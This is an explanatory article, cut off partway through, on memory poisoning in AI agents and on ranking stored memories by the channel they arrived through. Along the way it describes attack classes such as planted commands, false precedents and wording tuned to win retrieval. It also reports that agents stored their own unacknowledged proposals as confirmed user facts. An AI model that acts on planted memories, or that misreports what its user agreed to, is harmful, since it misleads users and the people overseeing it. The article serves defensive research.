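# Weighting an AI agent's memories by the channel they came from

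## How does an agent's memory work, and how can false text get into it?

An AI agent is a large language model that can use software tools, for example to search the web, read e-mail or book a flight. Many agents also have a memory, a store of text from earlier conversations and tasks. When a new request comes in, the agent searches the store and gives the model the best matches, usually the passages closest in meaning to the request. Weighting memories by channel means also considering how each passage got into the store, so that a sentence the user typed ranks above an equally relevant one from a web page. The main reason to do this is to protect against memory poisoning, in which somebody gets false or harmful text into the store and the agent later relies on it.

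### From a sentence to a memory and back

A language model draws on two sources of information: what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and the text in front of it, called its context. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Agent memory works in much the same way. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the two by what the system searches. Classical RAG searches a fixed outside collection, while an agent searches a memory that it keeps adding to as it works. The survey acknowledges that this distinction has blurred.

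Suppose a user tells a travel assistant that she likes an aisle seat and won't fly before 9 a.m. When the session ends, the simplest memory systems store her message unchanged. Others use a language model to extract a fact from it ("the user avoids flights before 9 a.m.") or summarise the whole conversation. A separate embedding model then turns the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. This model has been trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The system stores the text and its embedding together.

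In June she asks for a morning flight to Lisbon. The system embeds that request too and compares it with every stored embedding, usually by cosine similarity:

sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the embedding of the request (the query) and m is the embedding of a memory. The top of the fraction is their dot product, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), the flight preference (0.6, 0.8, 0), and an old note about printer ink (0, 0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the score is just the dot product, which is 0.96 for the preference and about 0.17 for the ink.

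The system sorts the memories by score and adds only the k highest to the model's context, next to the request. This step is called top-k retrieval. The other memories have no effect on the response. The model reads the memory about the nine o'clock rule and proposes a 10:40 departure.

The number of records retrieved per request, k, affects security as well as accuracy. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) varied k from its default of three in *MemPoison*, a benchmark of 1,227 poisoning cases. Agents failed most ordinary tasks with no retrieval, and their accuracy levelled off from one record upwards, but the harm from planted text kept growing with k. It grew fastest for attacks that spread a falsehood over several innocent-looking records, because those attacks work only if the agent retrieves the records together.

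Agents retrieve memories in different ways. Gao and colleagues scored records by shared words, not embeddings, in their main runs. Some agents skip the search and load their stored notes at the start of every session.

### Three channels, one score

Gao and colleagues sort incoming text into three channels: user input, tool returns and messages from other agents. The travel assistant might hold one ordinary memory from each:

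- From the user: she won't fly before nine.
- From a tool, here an airline's booking system: the Tuesday flight to Lisbon leaves from Terminal 2.
- From another agent, one that handles expenses: the company pays up to €400 for a trip within Europe.

Cosine similarity compares the embedding of the query with the embedding of the memory. Neither embedding includes the channel the memory came from unless someone wrote it into the text. Otherwise, a sentence gets the same score whether it came from the user's message or a web page.

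Suppose the assistant once read and stored this sentence from a travel site: "for morning flights to Lisbon, this user prefers the 6 a.m. departure". It matches the June request more closely than the user's own remark does, because it repeats the request's wording. Suppose it scores 0.99 and her remark scores 0.96. If k is 1, the model receives only the false sentence. If k is 2, it receives both, with the false one ranked first.

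Measurements on undefended agents are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues tested ten language models and counted how often planted text changed the response to the one the attacker wanted. The averages were 60.6% for text planted through user input, 63.8% through tool returns and 63.9% through messages from other agents. They conclude that tools and other agents are the more critical attack surface. A difference of about three percentage points seems weak evidence for that, and one of the ten models, GLM-4-32B, shows the opposite order. It is safer to conclude that all three channels are about equally vulnerable without a defence.

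### Why poisoning outlasts the conversation

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful text stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions. It grew out of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. If the agent has no memory, an injected instruction is gone when the session closes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an e-mail that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a user preference may leak every invoice from then on, long after the e-mail has left its context.

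For this to work, the agent must write the false text to memory, a later request must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. Yang and colleagues followed a single piece of planted text through all three stages in five memory systems. Four of them stored the text, or a recognisable version of it, in about 98% of runs or more. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, stored it in 61%. Retrieval rates differed much more between systems. A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 90% of later tasks, and Graphiti in 33%. When the text was retrieved, the agent carried out the attacker's aim only about a quarter of the time, or less with Mem0. For A-MEM, that is 21% of all later tasks. These figures are for untuned text. After an automated process had revised the wording against each memory system, A-MEM's figure rose to 44%.

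Several things keep a planted memory alive. An agent that acts on it may store a record of having done so, and then the store holds two entries pointing the same way. Cleaning up is hard for a similar reason. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, note that deleting the visible entry can leave copies behind in summaries, search indexes and shared stores. Nor does the text have to do anything at first. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study fabricated memories about the user that lie dormant and resurface over several later conversations. Time alone doesn't reliably help either: more than thirty sessions after the planted text arrived, agents using the memory system Letta were still carrying out the attacker's aim on roughly 15% of tasks in one of Yang and colleagues' set-ups. (A long history of ordinary conversation,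 stored beforehand, brought Letta's figure to zero.)

The early demonstrations differ mostly in how much access the attacker needed. PoisonedRAG attacked document collections with five texts per target question, tuned so that the search would return them, and succeeded roughly 90% of the time according to Karunanidhi (2026), *Utility Under Attack*. AgentPoison (2024) planted entries in an agent's memory that a hidden trigger later retrieves, and Lin and colleagues report a success rate of at least 80% with under 0.1% of the store poisoned. MINJA (2025) needs no direct access to the store, because the attacker only sends the agent queries and the agent writes the harmful record itself.

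### What a systematic test found

Each of those demonstrations covered one technique. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) set out to map the whole problem, assuming an outside attacker who can only place text where the agent will read it. This attacker can't access the memory directly, can't pose as the user and doesn't know which model the agent runs on.

They begin with what makes an agent write to memory, and find four cases:

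1. Some text tells the agent outright to remember something.
2. A standing policy in the agent's system prompt (the designer's fixed instructions) tells it to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges that the text qualifies.
3. The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent condenses its history into a summary.
4. The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a reusable procedure.

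Dash and colleagues call these four triggers "write channels", but the trigger doesn't depend on who supplied the text. The same web page could get into memory through any of the four.

Their six classes of attack exploit these triggers. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases across the six classes. In each case, the agent does a task that exposes it to the planted text. A language model judge then checks whether the text, or a paraphrase of it, has reached the store. Finally, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the agent follows the planted text. The tests covered two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

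Dash and colleagues report the second check only for cases that passed the first, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that passed both. The table gives the share stored before the slash and that product after it.

| Attack class | What the planted text does | OpenClaw: stored / stored and followed | HERMES: stored / stored and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | Orders the agent to remember something | 18% / 8% | 43% / 37% |
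| Conditional command insertion | Sets an order to take effect when the user gives a routine "yes" | 68% / 9% | 76% / 70% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | Repeats a claim until a summary treats it as important | 45% / 5% | 85% / 59% |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | States a falsehood as ordinary information | 8% / 0.5% | 65% / 27% |
| False precedent insertion | Describes a past success that never took place | 32% / 4% | 73% / 26% |
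| Skill-procedure insertion | Slips a harmful step into a task that the agent saves as a procedure | does not apply | 58% / 36% |

The agents differ far more than the attacks do. HERMES saves text more readily, condenses its memory once it passes 2,200 characters, and puts its stored notes into the system prompt at the start of each session, so it sees a planted note without searching for it. OpenClaw sees its memories only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that writing freely and recalling automatically make memory useful on long tasks but also make it easy to poison. This explanation is plausible but not established, because they tested only two agents and one model. The set-up was also somewhat artificial, because the agent received planted text from e-mail, Slack and web pages in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction not to trust it.

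The fourth row of the table matters most for channel weighting. A falsehood stated as ordinary information contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it. PromptArmor, the best of the four prompt-injection detectors in the study, caught 84% of the attacks with overt signs of manipulation but 43% of those without.

### Two ways to count the damage

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended answer or action occurs. Dash and colleagues, however, apply the term to the first check alone, so their 67% average for HERMES is how often poisoned text was written to memory, whether or not the agent later used it.

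Karunanidhi prefers utility retained, which is accuracy under attack divided by accuracy without an attack. The two measures can rank memory systems in opposite orders. For example, two systems might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly without an attack, and an attacker might plant a false answer to every question.

| | Correct | Attacker's answer | Other wrong answer or "I don't know" | Attack success rate | Utility retained |
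|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 60/80 = 75% |
| System B | 24 | 10 | 66 | 10% | 24/80 = 30% |

B's attack success rate is half as high, but B has lost most of its usefulness because the planted text crowded out the true memories and left the model unable to answer.

Karunanidhi measured this kind of loss on LongMemEval, a benchmark that places the answer to each question among around fifty sessions of chat. For each of 120 questions, a crude attack added three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in plain words, for example that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the true number is 20. The false exchanges made up 1.2% of the store. With no defence at retrieval, a false exchange ranked first for every question, and together they filled a fifth of the retrieved context. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, which leaves 35% of the utility. Karunanidhi attributes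 even that remainder to the model's readiness to abstain.

Utility retained can also miss a successful attack, because an attacker who wants one fraudulent payment doesn't need to disrupt anything else. In the longest runs by Yang and colleagues, the agents still completed their ordinary tasks about as well as before. But in 45% of those runs with the memory system Memora, they also carried out the attacker's aim at least once.

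## What does the channel reveal about a memory's reliability?

Ranked by similarity alone, the false sentence about the 6 a.m. departure came out above the user's own remark. To correct for this, a designer has to score something besides relevance, and there are at least four candidates. For that sentence they are:

- the channel: a tool return, because the assistant's browsing tool fetched the page
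- the author: whoever posted it on the travel site
- the wording: calm and specific, with no command in it
- the truth of the claim: false, since she won't fly before nine

Some of these are much harder to find out than others. The software already has the channel on record because it called the browsing tool. Identifying the author requires a check such as a login or a digital signature, and the travel site may offer neither. Any program can examine the wording, though it's unclear how much weight calm wording should get. Checking whether the sentence is true takes outside evidence, which only the user has here.

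One inbox can carry messages from hundreds of people, so the channel alone may not identify a memory's author. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore stores the writer of each memory separately from its trust level. Scoring authors on their past conduct can also fail. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a "sleeper" agent that builds trust through a long period of good behavior and then starts planting false memories.

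### A label that doesn't depend on the truth

Aegis, the open-source memory system that Karunanidhi tested, assigns a trust level to each memory when storing it. The level depends only on the channel, so nobody has to decide whether the text is true. A program that writes to the store may declare a lower level than its own but not a higher one.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) also explicitly assumes that the label comes from an authenticated channel, such as a tool that signs its responses, and never from the text. A web page that describes itself as "bank-confirmed" is therefore still labeled as a web page. The software also has to attach the label when the text arrives because, as Dash and colleagues point out, the model can't reliably tell which text came from where once several sources share one context.

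The price of this convenience is that the label is only correlated with truth. Attackers find some channels easier to write to than others, and some channels carry better-informed people, but neither fact settles whether a particular sentence is true. One of Karunanidhi's test corpora makes the gap easy to calculate. Planted falsehoods made up 1.18% of it and harmless text labelled untrusted made up 18.7%. Every planted memory carried the untrusted label, but the share of untrusted memories that were planted was only

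1.18 / (1.18 + 18.7) ≈ 6%

If the harmless untrusted text had made up 1% of the corpus, a memory with the same label would have had a 54% chance of being planted. How much a channel reveals therefore depends on what else arrives through it, which varies between deployments.

### Four ways to sort the same text

Designers agree that memories from different sources should carry different implications for trust, but they disagree about what those implications are. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, recommends distinguishing between memories from users, tools and other agents. MemLineage has three classes of source. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) scores a source by whether it is inside the organisation and whether it has passed an identity check. Louck has four origins, each with a limit on what it may authorise.

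The table shows these schemes and Aegis applied to two of the travel assistant's memories: the departure terminal, which came from the airline's booking system, and the €400 limit, which came from the expenses agent.

| System | Levels, from least to most trusted | Airline's booking system | Expenses agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Karunanidhi) | Untrusted 0.0; unknown 0.5; internal 0.7; privileged 0.85; system 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
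| MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou) | External; semi-trusted; trusted | Semi-trusted, if sandboxed or audited | External, if an outside party runs it |
| MemSentry (Roy and Basu) | External unverified 0.0; external verified and internal unverified 0.5; internal verified 1.0 | 0.5 with an identity check, otherwise 0.0 | 1.0 with an identity check, otherwise 0.5, if the company runs it |
| Louck | Untrusted external (may authorise nothing); agent (may inform); trusted tool and user (may act) | Trusted tool, if on an approved list and given trusted inputs | No class |

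The same terminal number gets the lowest level in Aegis but the same level as a statement from the user in Louck's scheme. Some of this difference could be because the levels have different uses. Aegis uses them to rank memories, MemSentry to decide what to store, and MemLineage and Louck to decide which memories may justify a sensitive action such as a payment. But authorising a payment is riskier than ranking memories, which should call for stricter treatment of tools, yet Louck's scheme is more lenient. The designers seem to disagree about tools. Aegis treats all tool output as a way in for attackers, while Louck lets a deployer mark particular tools as trusted.

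Part of the disagreement about other agents is over vocabulary. Louck's "agent" class covers notes that an agent writes for itself, and Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. Aegis treats writes from other agents as untrusted. A designer who gave the expenses agent's message Louck's "agent" level would be using that level for a kind of message it wasn't meant to cover.

A memory can gain trust when its channel label goes missing. Karunanidhi describes the Aegis hierarchy as having four tiers but lists five values, including 0.5 for "unknown". The project's own page, Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, names only the other four. At 0.5, an unknown memory outranks an equally relevant one known to have come from a tool, so a web page would rank higher without its label. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, avoid this by ranking "unknown"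 lowest of six levels, below external text, trusted tools, the user's history, things the user has confirmed, and the system itself.

Not every design ranks the user near the top. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, puts user instructions in the same "untrusted by default" domain as web content, tool outputs and external agents.

### Where the usual order fails

MemLineage's classes imply an order that many people would start from, with the user first, then tools, then other agents. This order works well enough for the nine o'clock rule, but it's easy to find cases where it goes wrong.

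Suppose a user tells the assistant that her fare includes a checked bag, but the booking system's record shows that it doesn't. She is honest but mistaken, and if the assistant ranks its memory of her statement above the record, she will have to pay a fee at the airport. She is the authority on her own preferences, but not on an airline's baggage rules. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of agents' long-term memory, takes the user-first principle to an extreme by requiring every stable "fact" about the outside world to originate in a statement by the user, not in a tool's return. This requirement excludes planted web text from the category, but also the airline's correct baggage rule.

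The user might also copy a page of travel tips into the chat. The channel is then the user, although a stranger wrote the text, so a system that never looks at content will trust the stranger as much as the user. In its January 2026 guidance on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic puts documents shared by a user in the same group as search results and other tool output, and tells the model to treat any instructions inside them as information. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, had a similar rule for attachments and for text in quotation marks or in a data format. These are instructions to a model, not rules for labelling memories, but a memory system could apply them wherever borrowed text is clearly separated from the user's own words, for example by treating file uploads as a separate channel. Plain text pasted into the message box has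 no such separation.

Tools are the hardest category because they include both payroll databases and web searches. A payroll database is probably more reliable about an employee's salary than the employee, who may have forgotten the last rise. A web search returns whatever strangers have published. The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, classes an internal database as trusted, but not e-mails, scraped pages or responses from third-party services. The payroll database can be trusted because few people can write to it. Even so, one record might combine a salary figure with a comment that an outsider typed into a form, so the framework lets a single tool call return items with different labels.

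Authentication can make a search tool look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues stress that their "trusted tool" level confirms only that the tool sent the response, not that the contents are trustworthy. If the tool read external data, its output inherits the lower trust of that data. Louck's rule is based on what went into the call. That works when the input is an attacker's text, but a search query typed by the user is a trusted input, and the results are still written by strangers. The protection then depends on someone keeping search engines off the approved list.

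The last difficult case is an agent that passes on what the user said. The expenses agent might report, "she told me she'll only take direct flights." The words are hers, but they arrive on the least trusted channel, so they could be given less weight than a travel blog. Giving relayed words extra weight would be a mistake, because any agent can claim to be relaying. A digital signature with the user's own key could prove she wrote the message if the agent forwarded it unchanged, but not if the agent paraphrased it.

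An agent's reports about what its user wants call for caution. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored after conversations in which the agent proposed something and the user never acknowledged it. The agents recorded between 86% and 100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user. An agent may therefore sincerely report that the user wants direct flights when the agent itself had suggested them.

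These cases suggest that one weight per channel is too coarse. The trust given to a source should depend on the subject. For example, an agent should trust the user most about her preferences, but payroll data most about her salary. The "tool" channel should also be split by who can write to the data behind each tool. Someone would then have to set and maintain more labels, with more chances of getting them wrong.

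### Scoring the text instead

Finer labels don't help when honest and hostile text share a channel. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and whose memory is shared by all the staff. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks for a legitimate calculation and adds that patient A's data is now stored under patient B's number. If the agent saves this to memory, a later question about patient A may return the wrong person's records. A channel label would give the attacker's entry the same weight as any other user's.

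Sunil and colleagues use content-derived trust, which means inferring trust from the memory itself. Their system works in four steps:

1. A guard, running on the same language model as the agent, rates the agent's output for code safety, relevance to the question and agreement with the correct answer.
2. Further checks adjust the rating. They compare the answer with the dataset's answer key, optionally rerun the code in isolation, and look for dangerous code and for phrases such as "Refer X to Y". The result is a trust score between 0 and 1, and the system stores only entries that score high enough and have no critical failure.
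3. At retrieval, the system lowers each score according to the entry's age. It then drops entries that fall below a threshold or match a known poisoning phrase.
4. It ranks the rest by a combination of trust and textual similarity to the question, and gives the best ones to the model as examples.

The answer key is an advantage that a working hospital wouldn't have. Sunil and colleagues tested the system on 101 poisoned queries, once with each of two models.

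| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned entries among those stored | 0 | 54 |
| Trust scores of stored entries | none stored | all 1.0 |
| Trust scores of rejected entries | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.28 to 0.40 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no poisoned entries only because it was empty, so it was no use to the agent. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, about two-thirds of the stored entries were poisoned, and all of these had the maximum score, so a retrieval threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter", because well-phrased attacks passed when the model rated them with high confidence. Using one model as both agent and guard probably weakened the defence, since a justification that gets past the agent will probably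 get past the guard too.

Neither run properly tested the time decay, because the first left nothing to decay and in the second every entry kept a score of 1.0. There are still reasons to doubt its value. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, notes that facts about a user go out of date at different speeds, so no single decay rate fits them all. A patient's blood type should outlast a note about this week's medication. Decay also favours the most recent entry, which may well be the poisoned one.

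Ordinary, correct memories protected the agent rather better than the scoring did. In a separate test with no defence, Sunil and colleagues put six correct entries in the store beforehand, two of them about the targeted patient. Attack success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 62% to under 7%.

### What each approach can and can't catch

Two runs of one system aren't much evidence against content scoring in general, and it did better in other tests. In a study of eight models, Louck used a language model as a judge to flag malicious memories. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 11%, while the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 93%. The judge worked best against blatant attacks, whose success rate fell from 44% to under 7%.

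Attacks that read as harmless are hard to detect from their text. Louck tested a judge on attacks whose untrusted origin had been hidden, for example by a summary, and varied how suspicious an item had to be before the system blocked it. The threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, and 26% of attacks succeeded when the system allowed every legitimate action. No threshold in between separated attacks from legitimate actions, because both looked benign.

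A plain falsehood is even harder to detect because it can read just like a true statement, as the wrong Spotify count does. Karunanidhi's content screen caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in one benchmark but refused none of the 360 false memories in the poisoning test.

An attacker can't improve a memory's channel label by rewriting its text. Checking the label is also fast. Louck's check takes about 1.3 microseconds, compared with roughly two seconds for a judge. But the label can't distinguish an honest colleague from a malicious one on the same channel, and using it reduces the weight given to a stranger's information even when it is correct.

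MemSentry uses both signals. It quarantines everything from unverified outsiders, whatever the text says. For verified insiders, it relies on a classifier that reads the wording, and it sends risky writes to a person for review. In tests on 1,000 messages written by GPT-4, it caught every external attack. That result follows from the quarantine rule. The 300 attacks also appear to be the same messages as the 300 from unverified outsiders, so the rule had no harmless outside messages to quarantine by mistake. The results for insiders are more informative because they depend on the classifier. Roy and Basu found that messages with similar wording but opposite effects on security remained difficult to tell apart.

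A system that combines the two signals should let suspicious wording lower a memory's trust, but it shouldn't let reassuring wording raise that trust above the level the memory's channel allows. Otherwise an attacker on a low-trust channel only has to write something reassuring, which was enough to get 54 poisoned entries into the hospital agent's memory.

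## How is a trust weight combined with relevance?

A channel label affects the agent's answer only if it changes which memories reach the model, or their order. A designer can add a trust weight to the similarity score or multiply the two. The designer can also use the lower of channel trust and content-derived trust, exclude memories below a trust threshold, or limit how many low-trust memories are retrieved.

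Two more requests to the travel assistant show how these rules differ. In the first, the user asks how much she may spend on a hotel in Lisbon. Weeks ago, in a long message about something else, she mentioned that her company pays at most €150 a night. That memory has a similarity of 0.50 to her question. A planted sentence from a travel site, "the hotel budget for Lisbon is €400 a night", has a similarity of 0.82. The difference of 0.32 is realistic, because Karunanidhi's false memories scored that much higher than the genuine evidence by reusing the question's wording.

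In the second request, she asks whether the Lisbon metro will be running on Friday. The assistant has stored a notice from the operator's website announcing a strike that day, which has a similarity of 0.95. It has also stored her remark that the Paris metro was crowded, which has a similarity of 0.45 and does not answer her question.

A good rule would rank her remark first for the hotel and the strike notice first for the metro. Ranking by similarity alone puts the right memory first only for the metro.

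### Why the system must fetch more than k memories

Suppose k is 2 and the travel site planted two false sentences about the hotel budget, with similarities of 0.82 and 0.80. If the system takes the two closest memories and then applies trust weights, it can only reorder the false sentences, because the user's remark wasn't retrieved. The system therefore has to fetch a larger pool, rescore it with the trust weights, and pass only the best k memories to the model.

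*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) fetches 3k documents to fill k places, so it has 15 candidates when k is 5. Aegis also fetches more than it needs. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead applies trust scores to only the k documents most similar to the query. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues had expected the trust scores and a later vote among three language models to recover the right answer as long as less than half of the retrieved documents were poisoned. On one corpus the limit was about 21%, and a single poisoned document makes up 20% when k is 5.

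Planted sentences can still fill a larger pool. If 15 of them were closer to the question than the user's remark, they would take every place in a pool of 15. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring every record in the store. This is practical because its store, which several agents share, starts empty for each task. A system with years of memories could instead search each channel separately and merge the results, so that many records from one channel couldn't push the others out of the pool.

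### Adding trust to similarity

Aegis scores each memory m with a weighted sum:

score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + w_e · e(m) + w_d · d(m) + w_p · p(m)

Here sim(q, m) is the cosine similarity and τ(m) is the trust level of the memory's channel. The other terms cover how useful the memory has proved (e), its age (d) and further provenance data (p). Each w is a weight.

Suppose a trusted and an untrusted memory are equal on the last three terms. Call their similarities s_t and s_u, and their trust levels τ_t and τ_u. The untrusted memory ranks higher if

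w_s · s_u + w_t · τ_u > w_s · s_t + w_t · τ_t

Collecting the similarities on one side and dividing by w_s gives

s_u − s_t > w_t · (τ_t − τ_u) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted memory needs to outrank a trusted one. Aegis gives the user's messages a trust level of 0.7 and web pages 0.0, so the trust gap is 0.7. Aegis's released version had a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, which makes the margin 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tested a trust weight of 0.35 with a similarity weight of 0.45, which raises the margin to 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544.

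The planted hotel budget scores 0.32 higher on relevance than the user's remark, so it ranks above the remark with the released weights and below it with the heavier ones. But the heavier weights also rank the strike notice below a remark about Paris, even though the notice scores 0.50 higher on relevance. Karunanidhi's experiments showed the same pattern, as the released weights had no measurable effect and the heavier ones excluded untrusted memories altogether.

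Only the ratio of the two weights matters for the margin. *MemX* (2026), a memory system that also ranks by a weighted sum, makes the same point about its own weights, which sum to 0.85. In Aegis, the ratio of trust weight to similarity weight more than tripled between the two settings, from 0.25 to about 0.78.

A setting in between would handle both requests. Weights of 0.30 for trust and 0.50 for similarity give a margin of 0.42, which stops the planted budget and lets the strike notice through. But Karunanidhi argues that no setting is usable, because the similarity an attacker can gain is about as large as the differences between ordinary memories. The experiments covered only two settings, so for the others the argument rests on arithmetic, but it's a good argument. If the attacker more or less repeated the user's question and raised the planted sentence's similarity to 1.0, its lead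 would be 0.50, the same as the strike notice's, and no margin could separate them.

The margin also determines when weighting excludes untrusted memories altogether. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so with a margin of 0.544 no untrusted memory can outrank a trusted one whose similarity is above 0.456. One such trusted memory keeps untrusted memories out of first place, and if the agent retrieves k memories, k such trusted memories keep them out of the context. Karunanidhi retrieved 15 memories from stores of about 250 exchanges, most of them trusted, so there were plenty of candidates for those 15 places. With a margin of 0.175, the trusted memories would need similarities above 0.825 to have the same effect.

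The three terms left out of the derivation can change the margin. For example, if the planted sentence is newer and gains 0.05 from the age term, the margin at the released weights falls from 0.175 to (0.105 − 0.05) / 0.60, or about 0.09.

Adding scores also works well only if they are on similar scales. Keyword search scores can be well above 1, so a trust term worth at most 0.35 would barely change the total. *REMORA* (2026), a voice-based memory assistant, avoids this problem by combining ranks instead of scores. Each type of search produces its own ranked list, and a memory gets more points the higher it ranks in each list. REMORA doesn't rank by trust, and trust would fit awkwardly here because all memories from the same channel would tie.

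### Multiplying similarity by trust

The product rule is shorter:

score(m) = sim(q, m) × λ(m)

Here λ(m) is the trust weight of the memory's source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon use this rule for health documents, with weights from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. A report from an organisation gets 0.70 and a user's post on a website gets 0.40. Suppose the travel assistant gives 0.7 to what its user says and 0.4 to web pages. An untrusted memory wins if s_u · λ_u > s_t · λ_t, which is the same as

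s_u / s_t > λ_t / λ_u

So an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one only if its similarity is more than 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times as high. The planted budget ranks below the trusted memory because its similarity is only 0.82 / 0.50 = 1.64 times as high, while the strike notice ranks above it at 0.95 / 0.45 = 2.11 times.

| Rule | Hotel: user's remark | Hotel: planted budget | Metro: remark about Paris | Metro: strike notice |
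|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0.500 | **0.820** | 0.450 | **0.950** |
| Sum, trust 0.15 and similarity 0.60 | 0.405 | **0.492** | 0.375 | **0.570** |
| Sum, trust 0.35 and similarity 0.45 | **0.470** | 0.369 | **0.448** | 0.428 |
| Product, 0.7 and 0.4 | **0.350** | 0.328 | 0.315 | **0.380** |

The higher score for each request is in bold. Of these four rules, only the product gets both requests right, but the example favors it, since a sum with a margin of 0.42 would also get both right. Under the product, the planted budget would get the higher score if its similarity rose above 0.875.

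More generally, the two rules differ in how they treat weak matches. If the best trusted memory has a similarity of only 0.20, an untrusted memory needs a similarity of at least 0.35 to outrank it under the product, a lead of 0.15. Under the heavier sum, it still needs a lead of 0.544. The product therefore penalizes untrusted memories less when the trusted ones are poor matches, which seems right.

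That advantage disappears when all the similarities are close together, as they might be in a store about one subject. If they all fall between 0.60 and 0.90, the largest possible ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. This is below the required 1.75, so every trusted memory outranks every untrusted one, and the product acts as a ban, just as the sum did. The best untrusted match scores 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36, while the least relevant trusted memory scores 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42. Raising the web's weight from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower the required ratio to 1.4 and let some untrusted memories outrank trusted ones again, but it would also let the planted hotel budget win.

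Multiplying several penalties together makes it more likely that a record is effectively banned. Wang and colleagues compute trust as a product of factors, including ones for the source, the writer and any summarising along the way. An untrusted or poisoned source anywhere in a record's history multiplies the total by 0.25. The record then needs four times the similarity of an otherwise identical clean one to match it, so it can never beat one whose similarity is above 0.25. Wang and colleagues describe the product as demoting doubtful evidence, not discarding it. This is accurate when fewer than five clean records compete for the five places, but a large store would usually have more.

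Trust levels designed to be added to relevance may not work when multiplied by it. Aegis gives web pages a trust level of 0.0, so multiplying would reduce every web page's score to zero, however relevant the page was. Multiplying also favors untrusted memories when similarity is negative, because a lower weight brings the score closer to zero. For example, a similarity of −0.20 becomes −0.08 on the untrusted channel but −0.14 on the trusted one. Wang and colleagues prevent this by setting negative similarities to zero.

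Weighting can increase the number of planted documents retrieved. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found this for two of their ten test questions. They suggest that the weights had pushed out harmless documents from low-trust sources, which let planted ones move up.

### Taking the lower of two trust scores

The previous rules need a single trust number for each memory. A system that also judges the wording has two, and has to merge them first. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, uses the minimum:

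trust(m) = min(channel trust, content-derived trust)

Singh's content scorer gave confidently phrased falsehoods an average of 0.96 and hedged ones 0.25. If the planted hotel budget scores 0.96 for wording and 0.4 for its channel, its trust is the lower score, 0.4, and the table stays the same. Averaging the two scores would raise its trust to 0.68 and its product score to 0.82 × 0.68 ≈ 0.56, well above the user's remark at 0.35.

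The minimum can still help an attacker when the honest source is tentative. If the user had said "I think the limit might be €150", her wording might have scored 0.25. Her remark's product score would then fall to 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125, below the planted budget's 0.328.

Singh applies the minimum to something other than ranking. The memory system in the paper, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates the probabilities with each new report. With two possible values, a report with trust r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r):

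- at r = 0.8, the odds quadruple
- at r = 0.5, they stay the same
- at r = 0.2, they fall to a quarter

This explains why repetition didn't help the attacker in Singh's simulations when the channel's trust was 0.5 or less. The protection failed above about 0.55. In a ranking, by contrast, each of fifty planted sentences has its own chance at a place. Oddly, though, the update rule counts a report from a channel below 0.5 as evidence against what it states, even when the report is true.

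### Thresholds and caps

A hard threshold keeps a memory only if its trust is at least some value θ:

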